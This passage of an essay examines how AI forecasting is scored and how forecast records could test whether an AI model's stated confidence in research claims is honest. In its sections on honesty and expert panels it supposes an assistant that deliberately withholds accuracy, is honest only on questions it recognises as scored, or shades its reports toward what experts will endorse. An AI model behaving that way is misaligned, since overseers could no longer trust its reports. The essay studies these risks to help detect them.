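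The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. Both the live Metaculus results and ForecastBench's extrapolation support this, and the Metaculus results are the stronger evidence.

### Matching the market by copying it

ForecastBench's tournament prompts include a market price for each market question, and some models repeat it almost exactly. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. The model matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

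Copying a market's forecast can be honest, since someone who trusts the market more than their own judgment believes its number. But the copied forecast adds no information, because the price was already public, and it doesn't indicate how the assistant would judge a research claim that nobody has bet on.

In *The Copier Line* (August 2026), Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the price in the prompt unchanged would get a Brier Index of about 70.9 on market questions. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when given the price, lower than if they had copied it exactly. Without the price they scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time.

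Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The correction matters because, among so many entries, some will beat the market by luck. Dominus estimated that about 90 entries were close enough to the market that luck could put them ahead, which would produce about two false winners. Before the correction, two entries did significantly better than the market: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecaster median (p = 0.017).

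Dominus argues that the results for the superforecasters and Cassi's system should be read without the correction, since other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human standard before anyone knew their scores. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was leading on market questions, so its selection could be partly due to luck.

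The test was also harder than beating the price in the prompt, which dated from ten days before the deadline. The difficulty adjustment uses the price on the deadline itself, which is more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084), so an entry that copied the older price exactly would tend to score slightly below the market. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored higher than copying the older price would, though that count isn't adjusted for luck. The institute defends the later price by saying that tournament entrants can look it up with search tools.

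This doesn't refute the parity result, since an AI system can match the superforecasters even if neither reliably beats the market, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. But parity may partly reflect the use of market prices. Cassi's method compares its forecast with the market price and has a language model reconsider when the two disagree strongly. This step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. In a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, described by Good Judgment, an AI system did as well as the market and wrote in its reasoning that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

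Withholding the market price better shows what a model can work out alone. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions with neither prices nor search. On the later questions, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, while always stating the base rate would have scored about 0.216. The models therefore had some information about the individual questions, but not much. Newer systems with search tools do far better, though search also gives them access to other people's forecasts.

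Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on KalshiBench, a set of 300 questions from the betting exchange Kalshi. Four of them scored worse than the base rate, which scored 0.24 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.5 narrowly beat it with 0.227, and GPT-5.2 did worst with 0.433.

However, the low scores may come partly from a misunderstanding. The prompt requested a yes-or-no answer and then the model's confidence that the answer was yes. GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. If its numbers had been chances of a yes, it would have predicted yes almost every time and been right about 40% of the time, the share of questions that resolved yes. But its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time. It had probably stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so the scoring treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". Testers can mistake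 this formatting problem for overconfidence if they don't check what the number refers to.

### How answers leak into backtests

Waiting for outcomes takes months or years, so developers often use backtests. They give a model a question from the past, try to restrict it to what people knew at the time, and immediately score its forecast against the known answer. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways the answer can reach the model. In parametric leakage, the training data contain the outcome. In feature leakage, the outcome is in the material the model receives with the question, such as search results.

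Developers try to prevent parametric leakage by using only events after a model's stated training cutoff, but these dates are rough. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023. The model, whose official cutoff was October 2023, did not report any such meeting. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the correct date. This might have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The study by Li and colleagues has a similar weakness, because its later questions start in June 2025 and the cutoffs it lists for three of the four Claude models are after that date.

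Search engines leak later information even when the tester restricts results by date. Publishers update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines. Search rankings can also reflect later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Filtering out articles that mention the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem. Some of those articles may originally have suggested the wrong answer, and removing them makes the question easier than it was at the time.

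A question can also reveal its own answer. If a tester in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth II, born in 1926, will live to 100, and the model knows that the tester already has the answer, it can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and at least 10% in another. Questions that software writes from old news reports have a different flaw, because news covers what happened far more than what didn't. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On the yes-or-no questions in the benchmark that included it, even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time.

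All these leaks make a forecaster look more skilful than it is, and they also distort the evidence about its honesty. A model that half-remembers an outcome may state 80% because that sounds like a forecast, and the tester couldn't tell that it was more certain. Live forecasts avoid this problem because nobody has the answer yet, but they don't prevent a model from copying other forecasters.

### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

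Even a long record on resolved questions is limited evidence about the assistant's 70% confidence in its explanation, because the two kinds of question differ. Question writers have to choose events with a clear outcome, and benchmark organisers need most of the outcomes soon. Metaculus's spring questions, for example, all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes ten-year forecasts, but the first of them will not resolve until 2034.

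Many of the questions that pass this selection are also close to settled. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Dataset questions are easier for forecasters who can look up records and calculate base rates, which language models do well. Good Judgment complained that even some market questions were of this type, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. For an explanation of a model's behaviour, there is no comparable record to consult, and often no agreed event that would confirm it.

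A model's forecasting skill on one topic doesn't reliably carry over to another, even among questions that do resolve. In the study by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on 34 geopolitical questions, its best category, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 on the same questions, its worst. The two models had nearly equal overall scores, so a tester who had seen only those would not have expected this gap, though with so few questions luck may explain much of it.

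In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems match top humans on ordinary questions, and that the field's main open problem is how quickly this skill fades on other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Causal questions are harder to score because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, as a substitute for the real world. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to observe the decision's effect directly.

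Questions about AI research itself may be the worst case. According to Alexander, both human and AI forecasters have underestimated progress in AI every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during the year, and AI solved one. A single miss is weak evidence of bad calibration, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction point to it. A team that trusted a forecaster because of its record on elections and share prices would have trusted it on AI too, where that trust was least deserved. Forecasts of experiments that nobody has run yet are closer to the questions researchers care about, but forecasts about which research will succeed may change the outcome by influencing where money and people go.

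### What a good record shows about honesty

A good live record rules out some kinds of misreporting on the questions it covers. An assistant that said 50% to everything would not match the Pros, and one that regularly hedged accurate beliefs would show calibration error. A good record also means that the assistant reported at least some of what it knew.

An assistant that matches human forecasters may still be withholding some of its accuracy, and its score doesn't show how much. Suppose its honest forecasts would score 0.06 and the superforecasters score 0.08, where lower is better. The assistant could make its reported forecasts less accurate until it also scored 0.08, and the leaderboard would rank the two equally. This possibility was easier to dismiss when humans were well ahead, because there was less reason to think that a model could forecast better than it reported. AI systems may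 be able to score much better than superforecasters.

Competition also weakens the incentive for honesty that a proper scoring rule provides. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark on which many questions depend on one election, with each side equally likely to win. If ten questions depend entirely on that election, an honest forecaster gives each a 50% probability and is sure to score 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and claims certainty scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score of 0.5 is worse, but the gambler has an even chance of finishing first. A developer who cares about the ranking may therefore train or select a system to report more confidence than it has. A benchmark that covers many unrelated topics, as ForecastBench does, makes this strategy less attractive.

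A tournament score may also not measure the honesty of any particular model. xAI's entry averaged eight forecasts from a preview of Grok 4.20. Cassi combined forecasts from several models, had another model analyse their reasoning, and compared the result with the market. These steps improve accuracy, but the final number may not match any model's internal confidence or stated forecast. The leaderboard also did not score the answers these models give users in ordinary conversation.

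The hardest problem for honesty is that scored questions are easy to recognise. Metaculus's standard prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview, gives the resolution criteria and specifies a format for the final probability. Random checks keep an assistant honest only if it can't tell which reports will be checked, and it can tell from this wording. An assistant that was honest only on questions with a deadline and resolution rules would still have an excellent record.

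To check whether an assistant's stated confidence changes when it expects a score, a tester could ask the same question in two forms, once with a deadline and resolution rules and once as a colleague might ask it in conversation. For an open research claim, the tester could add a date and a panel that will judge the answer. Suppose the assistant gives a proposed explanation a 70% chance in conversation and 45% when it expects a panel to score it. The tester would need to repeat the comparison over many claims, because the panel's verdict is a slightly different target from the truth and small changes of wording can also move a model's answers. A consistent drop would suggest that the assistant inflates its confidence when it expects no score. If the two numbers agree, the assistant may be honest in both settings or may be misreporting by the same amount in both.

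## Predicting the results of experiments not yet run

Many open research questions have no resolution date, but researchers can often derive experiments from them that would give a clear result within weeks. They record an assistant's prediction of the result, then run the experiment and score the prediction.

The record of a prediction must specify the setup, the measurement and the threshold for success, just as a forecasting question needs resolution rules. Language models rarely supply all of these details unprompted. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of what explanations add to experimental forecasts, models gave the direction of the expected change in 52 of 60 cases but its size in only one. When asked for a full prediction, they gave both in 59.

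### From a broad claim to three predictions

Suppose a team trains a language model on worked maths solutions that contain a mistake followed by a correction. The model then does better on maths tests than one trained on error-free solutions. An assistant gives a 70% chance that the improvement comes from the model learning to catch its own errors. The main rival explanation is that solutions with corrections are longer, so the model gets more practice with long arguments.

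The assistant makes three predictions. If the team replaces the mistakes and corrections with error-free text of the same length, at least half of the improvement will disappear. If the team inserts an error into a half-finished solution, the trained model will correct it at least ten percentage points more often than the comparison model. And the improvement will be larger on long problems than on short ones.

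For each result, the assistant gives one probability assuming the explanation is right and another assuming it is wrong. Its overall prediction is the average of the two, weighted 70 to 30. Bayes' rule then gives the explanation's new probability after each outcome. If the first prediction comes true, for example, the explanation's probability becomes 0.7 × 0.8 / 0.65, or 86%.

| Predicted result | Chance if explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Overall prediction | Explanation after success | Explanation after failure |
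|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the improvement disappears | 80% | 30% | 65% | 86% | 40% |
| More inserted errors corrected | 90% | 40% | 75% | 84% | 28% |
| Larger improvement on long problems | 70% | 60% | 67% | 73% | 64% |

The prediction about long problems is a poor test because the rival explanation makes it almost as likely. If all three predictions come true, the explanation's probability rises to 94%, assuming that the results are independent once we know whether the explanation is right. It stays below 100% because some other explanation could account for the same results.

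Breaking up the claim lets the team score the 65%, 75% and 67% predictions, but not the 70% confidence in the explanation itself. A second assistant might give the explanation only a 30% chance and still predict 65% for the first experiment, if it thinks the result is 90% likely under the explanation and 54% likely otherwise. The two assistants would get the same score on that experiment despite disagreeing about the claim.

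An experiment can also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, such as a coding error or a test set that is too small. And a claim about a training method usually covers many models and subjects, but a team with a limited budget will test the cheapest ones.

### Predicting laboratory results

For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) turned physics, biology and chemistry papers published after March 2025 into 405 prediction tasks. In each task, a model reads a description of an experiment and predicts the outcome. It answers by multiple choice, in words, or with a number that must fall within a range set by experts. They tested 15 models without web search: OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2; Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5; Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B; Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and 235B; and DeepSeek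 v3.

The models were right on 14% to 26% of the tasks, and experts working in their own subfields were right on about 20%. Both groups also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the outcome without running the experiment. These ratings can be tested for discrimination, meaning whether accuracy rises with the rating, but they can't be given a Brier score because they aren't probabilities. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever their ratings. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict to about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

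When Sehwag and colleagues instead sorted the models' answers by the experts' ratings, the models' accuracy rose with those ratings too. The models did better on the predictable questions but didn't recognise which questions those were. A laboratory could therefore use an expert's rating, but not the model's own, to decide which of a model's predictions to trust. This isn't evidence that the models misreported their confidence, since honest ratings can also be uninformative.

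All the leading developers in that test have since released newer models. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The models worked as agents, with web access, a graphics processor and up to eight hours per task. In each task, the agent reads a description of a set of related experiments, such as one chemical reaction with 13 different additives, and predicts how they rank by measured outcome. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0.

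On the 100 tasks built from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 0.478, but safety refusals left it with only 44 scored tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100. The typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum made its runs almost five times longer without improving its score. These results aren't directly comparable with SciPredict's, and they may understate what the models can do, because Tu and colleagues chose many of the tasks partly for their difficulty in trial runs that mainly used GPT-6 Astra.

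Another 16 tasks used unpublished experiments, which rules out leakage, and were chosen without regard to any model's score. Twelve of the thirteen tested configurations (GPT-6 Astra ran at two effort levels) ranked these experiments better than chance, but scores depended heavily on what the experiment measured. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery electrolytes by conductivity, but scores fell to between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking electrolytes from the same series by the voltage range they can withstand.

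Tu and colleagues scored only the agents' rankings, not their confidence, so SciPredict's finding about confidence remains untested on these newer models. An agent that understood conductivity but was guessing about voltage could not get credit for knowing the difference. The agents' rankings also correlated more strongly with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so a laboratory that treated agreement among agents as confirmation would often accept a shared mistake.

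### Predicting which AI research ideas work

Experiments on AI systems are often cheaper to run and easier to score than laboratory work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict the results of such experiments. Each model read descriptions of two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicted which would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 1,585 test pairs taken from conference papers, models such as o3 did no better than chance, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and equipped with a paper search was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language processing, this system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts.

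Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI agent. Researchers had already spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Excluding ties, the system picked the winner between the new idea and its baseline in 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The study scored only accuracy, so a barely favoured choice counted the same as a near-certain one.

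*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) showed that a much smaller model can learn the same task. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and trained an eight-billion-parameter model that was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. On newer leaderboards from other fields, their best model scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. Both scores are above chance, because a model had to choose the right idea in both orders, and independent guesses would do so only 25% of the time.

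Accuracy was again the main measure, with confidence scored only in an appendix. In one form of training, the model gained three points for a correct choice and lost three for a wrong one, however close the decision was. This scoring rewards the model for picking the more likely winner, but not for learning or reporting how likely it is to be right.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also asked for the size of the effect. They ran 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which took about 172,000 hours of processor time. Their main predictor, Claude Opus 5, read descriptions of the setup and a proposed change, then estimated the resulting gain. Its estimates had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the measured gains. When it could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting, the correlation rose to 0.77.

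These records mattered more than the choice of model. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models with the records (0.64) did better than the strongest without them (0.62). A model may therefore predict badly because it lacks relevant evidence, not because it reasons poorly. But Wang and colleagues asked the models only for the median gain to expect. That median is one point whether a model puts all its probability on a one-point gain or spreads it evenly from a four-point loss to a six-point gain.

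*The Little Scientist* (2026) had research agents predict a range for their code's score before running it. Depending on the setup, the actual score fell inside the range only 32% to 61% of the time. In four of the five setups, most scores outside the range fell below it, so the agents were too optimistic, and they didn't improve over the course of a run. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) goes further than most of this work by asking for the probability that new hypotheses are true and reporting discrimination and calibration separately.

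### Predicting which findings will appear

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked about published findings rather than individual experiments. Their benchmark, CUSP, has 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Most come from papers in Nature, Science and Cell or from prominent AI papers. They tested GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3.

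GPT-5.4 picked the correct method behind a finding from four options 79.2% of the time. But when asked whether a finding would appear by a certain date, all six models were right only about half the time, less often than if they had always said no (57%). Wu and colleagues also found that on these yes-or-no questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 31 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. On the questions about methods, the gap was only two to three points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

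The yes-or-no results are hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues made each question from a published result, restating it when the correct answer was "yes" and altering it when the correct answer was "no". One question was whether a certain type of opioid drug would, by December 2025, strengthen pain relief in mice without worsening side effects. GPT-5.4 answered no, reasoning that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. But the question existed only because a paper had reported the result, so this reasoning didn't apply as it would to a specific finding picked at random.

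GPT-5.4 also did hardly any better on findings from before its training cutoff (50.3%) than on later ones (49.1%). It could have read about the earlier findings, so poor foresight can't be the only reason for its low score. It may also have trouble telling a real finding from a slightly altered one.

The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. But every event in the benchmark had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who didn't know this would reasonably allow for later dates, so its predictions would seem too late.

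### Bias in the answer key

All answer keys built from published research have a version of this problem, because researchers publish successes more often than failures. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues on social science experiments, in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published and 60 points more likely to be written up at all.

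A gap of that size can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose researchers run 100 experiments, of which 40 succeed, and publish 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The published record then contains 24 successes and 12 failures. An assistant that predicts the true base rate of 40% for every experiment gets a Brier score of 0.24 on all 100 experiments, but 0.29 on the published ones. An assistant that always predicts 67% scores 0.31 on all 100 and 0.22 on the published ones. A developer who trained on the published record would reward the second assistant for overestimating the chance of success.

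Published successes can also be wrong. Chauhan defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan's rough figures are 92% and 36%, a gap of 56 percentage points. An assistant that correctly doubts a published effect would lose points if the answer key relied on the original paper.

Comparisons between ideas have a similar bias, since researchers seldom publish a new method that loses to older ones. In the test set of Mule and colleagues, the newer idea won 72% of the pairs from different years. Someone who knew the dates could be right about 67% of the time, more often than GPT-5, by picking the newer idea in those pairs and guessing on pairs from the same year. The descriptions leave out dates, but a model may recognise recent techniques. The trained model had learned more than this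 shortcut, since it was right on 70% of the pairs that the older idea won, compared with 85% of those that the newer one won. Newer ideas may also be better on average, and these data can't separate that from the effect of selective publication.

Wang and colleagues avoided the publication filter by running the experiments themselves and keeping the failures. *Predictive Credit* shows why the mix of successes and failures still affects how to interpret a model's accuracy. The models in that study predicted the direction of change correctly in 65 of 111 cases, but always predicting an improvement would have been correct in 64.

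Even a complete archive of results omits the experiments that nobody ran. If an assistant says an idea has a 5% chance of working, a laboratory will probably drop it, and nobody will learn whether 5% was too low. Scores then cover only the ideas that somebody thought worth trying, and the bias grows if the assistant's predictions influence that choice. The laboratory can correct this by choosing some experiments at random, including ones that everyone expects to fail.

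### From accurate predictions to honesty about the claim

In the maths example, even an excellent record on the experiments is only indirect evidence about the assistant's 70% for the explanation.

An assistant's predictions may not depend on the explanation it gives for them. Mule and colleagues found that one of their models stopped producing any reasoning during training, yet still chose the better idea 72.7% of the time. Another model tended to give superficial reasons, such as that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. An accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that the assistant used the explanation to reach it, or that the assistant believes the explanation.

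A tester can link the two by asking for the conditional probabilities in the table. Suppose the assistant predicts a result with 65% confidence, and says the result is 80% likely if the explanation is right and 30% likely otherwise. Its confidence in the explanation should then be (65 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 70%. If it tells users 90%, its numbers conflict, and the 90% is more suspect because it isn't scored. But careless arithmetic could also cause the conflict. A dishonest assistant could avoid the conflict by saying the result is 69% likely if the explanation is right, instead of 80%. One experiment can't reveal this change because nobody learns whether the explanation is right.

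It also matters who proposes the experiments. An assistant can protect its claim and still build up an excellent record by suggesting tests like the one on long problems, which would probably succeed whether or not the explanation is right. The tester should therefore choose experiments on which the rival explanations disagree most, or have someone who favours the rival choose them.

How an assistant spends a research budget can also indicate what it believes. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best human attempts with, on average, less than half the computing time, so a model's choice of experiments can reflect real knowledge. Suppose the assistant tells the team that error-catching is probably why the training works, but when given a budget to improve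 the method, it spends everything on longer solutions and nothing on corrections. It may have had another reason, such as cost, but if it keeps making such choices when the costs are equal, it probably believes more strongly than it admits that longer solutions are why the training works.

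## Scoring against what experts later conclude

Researchers usually need many results over several years to judge a broad claim, such as a theory of learning, because no single experiment can settle it. A tester can record an assistant's probability for such a claim now, ask a panel of experts about it later, and score the probability against their verdict. The verdict is a proxy for the truth, so the score is only as reliable as the experts' judgment.

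Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed something similar for human scientists. He complained that academia rewards being popular more than being right, and suggested that scientists bet on disputed claims. His main example is continental drift. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, and geologists began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. Under Hanson's scheme, Wegener could have opened a market on his theory, which an official body of geologists would judge a century later. He could then have offered bets at odds that implied at least a 20% chance that the theory would be upheld. Colleagues who called it impossible would have had to bet against him or leave those odds unchallenged.

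### Fixing the rules in advance

Suppose an assistant gives a 70% chance to the explanation that a model recognises safety tests without writing that it does. The tester might specify that 15 interpretability researchers from outside the assistant's developer will vote in December 2029, and that the explanation counts as right if at least two thirds of those with an opinion endorse it. The tester then computes the Brier score using the result of the vote as the outcome.

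Each of these choices can change the result. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) notes that real experts are hard to identify. Interpretability researchers may trust the tools behind the explanation more than safety-test builders do, so the two groups could judge the same evidence differently. A short wait gives the experts little new evidence, while a long one delays the score until the developer has replaced the assistant. The wording matters because more experts will agree that test awareness contributes to the good behaviour than that it is the main cause.

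*A self-governing, self-regulating system for assessing scientific predictive power* (2022) proposes that experts write the questions, predict the answers and later agree on the outcomes. They would decide beforehand how to make the measurements, which published sources count and how to treat statistical uncertainty. But experts who have made a prediction have an interest in how it is judged, so recruiting separate judges would be safer.

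The tester can collect votes once or use the Delphi method, in which a facilitator summarises the panel's answers after each round and the experts may revise them. The rounds continue until the experts agree or stop revising. More rounds mean more dropouts, and if the dissenters are the ones who leave, the panel will look more united than it was, so the tester should keep the first-round votes.

Panels often stay divided, and the rule for split votes changes what the assistant should report. Suppose it expects a 50% chance that the panel clearly endorses the explanation, a 25% chance that it clearly rejects it and a 25% chance of a split. If a split counts as a failure to endorse, the best report is 50%. If the tester drops split votes, the best report is 50/75, or 67%. If the tester instead scores the report against the share of experts who endorse the explanation, and the assistant expects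 that share to be 90% after a clear endorsement, 10% after a clear rejection and 50% after a split, the best report is the weighted average, 60%. All three reports come from the same beliefs, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

A tester could skip the panel and extract the consensus from published papers. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to do this for high-temperature superconductivity, whose mechanism is still disputed. The models recovered a coherent picture of the field, but the consensus differed between families of superconductors and changed over time. According to the paper, this method cannot decide between contradictory theories, because a claim's frequency or visibility in the literature doesn't make it true.

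### The best report is a forecast of the verdict

Suppose the assistant believes a claim with 70% confidence and thinks the later consensus will be right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The experts can endorse the claim because it is true and they get it right, or because it is false and they get it wrong. The probability of endorsement is therefore

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

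Suppose an assistant thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true but only 62% likely to be accepted by experts later. Under a proper scoring rule applied to the experts' conclusion, the assistant gets its best expected score by stating 62%. If the tester asked how likely the claim is to be true, 62% would misreport the assistant's belief. Honestly answering 70% would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.08², or 0.0064.

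A replication that sometimes gives the wrong verdict has the same effect on the best report. But replication errors are often due to chance, whereas experts share training, methods and career interests, so an assistant may be able to predict which way they will err. Suppose the explanation would discredit safety tests that most of the panel rely on. The assistant still believes it with 70% confidence, but expects the panel to endorse it with only 20% probability if it is true and 10% if it is false. The best-scoring report is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 17%. Honestly reporting 70% would worsen the expected Brier score by 0.53², or 0.28.

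The date of the verdict can have a similar effect. A geologist who was 70% sure of continental drift in 1915 would have scored best by stating a low probability if the panel met in 1930 and a much higher one if it met in 1980, even though the geologist's belief was the same in both cases.

*Part 2: Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a trial that had forecasters predict what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher, would conclude about ten historical claims from a book on the industrial revolution. She then researched eight of the claims, chosen at random. The combined forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting scored about the same as giving 70% to a yes-or-no outcome that happened. A group of online workers scored about the same as giving 5% to such an outcome, as did Van Nostrand's own quick initial estimates. The online workers spent less effort, but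 they were also at a disadvantage because they didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting.

The tester can partly fix this problem by asking both how likely the claim is to be true and how likely experts are to endorse it, then scoring only the second answer. The assistant that expects the field to be wrong can then answer 70% and 17%, with no penalty for answering the first question honestly. The reader can also compare the two answers to see that the assistant disagrees with the experts.

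The repair is partial because nothing rewards an honest answer to the first question either, so an assistant could state any probability of truth and keep its score. The tester could also ask how likely the experts are to endorse the claim if it is true and if it is false, then check whether all the numbers are consistent, but a dishonest assistant can choose consistent numbers. Scoring some of the truth answers later helps more. If the assistant often says that a claim is true but that the experts will reject it at first, the tester can wait another ten years, or pay for a decisive experiment on a random sample of those claims, and find out how often the assistant was right.

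### How often later evidence overturns a consensus

The 80% in this example is an assumption. The best measurements of how often experts are wrong come from medicine, where researchers sometimes run randomised trials of treatments that doctors already use. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched the Journal of the American Medical Association and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal of Medicine from 2011 to 2017. They found 3,017 trials of medical practices, of which 1,644 tested a practice already in use outside trials. In 415 of these, the practice did no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. Herrera-Perez and colleagues then looked for systematic reviews of the evidence and removed 19 cases in which a review contradicted the trial. That left 396 "medical reversals",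 or 24% of the trials of established practices. (Their own figure of 13% also counts trials of new practices.)

In one reversal, a trial with more than 2,500 patients tested thigh-length compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended after a stroke to prevent blood clots. Clots occurred in 10% of the patients who wore them and 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more adverse events.

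A similar study of cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals in 495 trials of established practices, or 13%. Both rates are much lower if we count only the reversals that a systematic review confirmed: 13% in the general journals and 4% in the cancer journals. These figures are probably underestimates, because most of the other cancer reversals had no systematic review.

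Neither study took a random sample of what doctors believe. Researchers are more likely to test a practice they already doubt, and editors of leading journals may prefer trials that overturn something, both of which would raise the rate. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as "established" when it had a guideline or evidence of use outside trials, even if it was not widely used, so some of the 396 practices may never have had a consensus behind them. But the count leaves out inconclusive trials, and some untested practices would fail if tested. The 24% is therefore good evidence that established practice is often wrong, but a poor estimate of how often a scientific consensus is wrong.

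A reversal rate also can't replace the 20% error rate in the formula. It measures the share of endorsed claims that turn out false, while the formula uses the probability that experts endorse a claim if it is false. In the 62% example, experts endorse 62 claims in 100, of which 6 are false, so about 10% of endorsed claims are wrong even though the experts err 20% of the time. Of the 38 claims they reject, 14 (37%) are true. Reversal studies cover only accepted practices, so they can't measure how often experts reject true claims, as geologists did with Wegener's.

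### Replaying past changes of opinion

Testers can try using a past consensus instead of waiting for a future one. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes doing this for research questions, with a pilot in astronomy. A system can retrieve only papers from before a certain date, and the test scores the questions it generates by what the scientific community did afterwards. The protocol can fully enforce that cutoff on retrieved documents, but not on what the underlying model learned in training, which the paper lists as a known threat.

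That threat is severe for past scientific disputes, because the training data of every current model includes their outcomes, such as the finding that the continents move. Instructing a model to ignore this information doesn't solve the problem. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled economic data even when instructed not to use information from after an earlier cutoff. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, excludes any question that was already open before a model's training cutoff. In science, this rule would exclude most important disputes, because they tend to stay open for decades.

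A cleaner solution is to train a model only on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English texts from 1700 to 1913. They removed modern traces such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. Teaching the model to answer questions could also have introduced modern knowledge, so they built its example answers from words in the historical documents. To test the cutoff, they measured the probability the model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. It assigned lower probabilities to events after 1913 than to earlier ones, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat.

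*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931, but some later information got into the training data. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the larger one had still learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the war. Modern documents can be misdated and included by mistake, and old ones can contain modern introductions or footnotes. One such document may be enough to reveal how a dispute ended.

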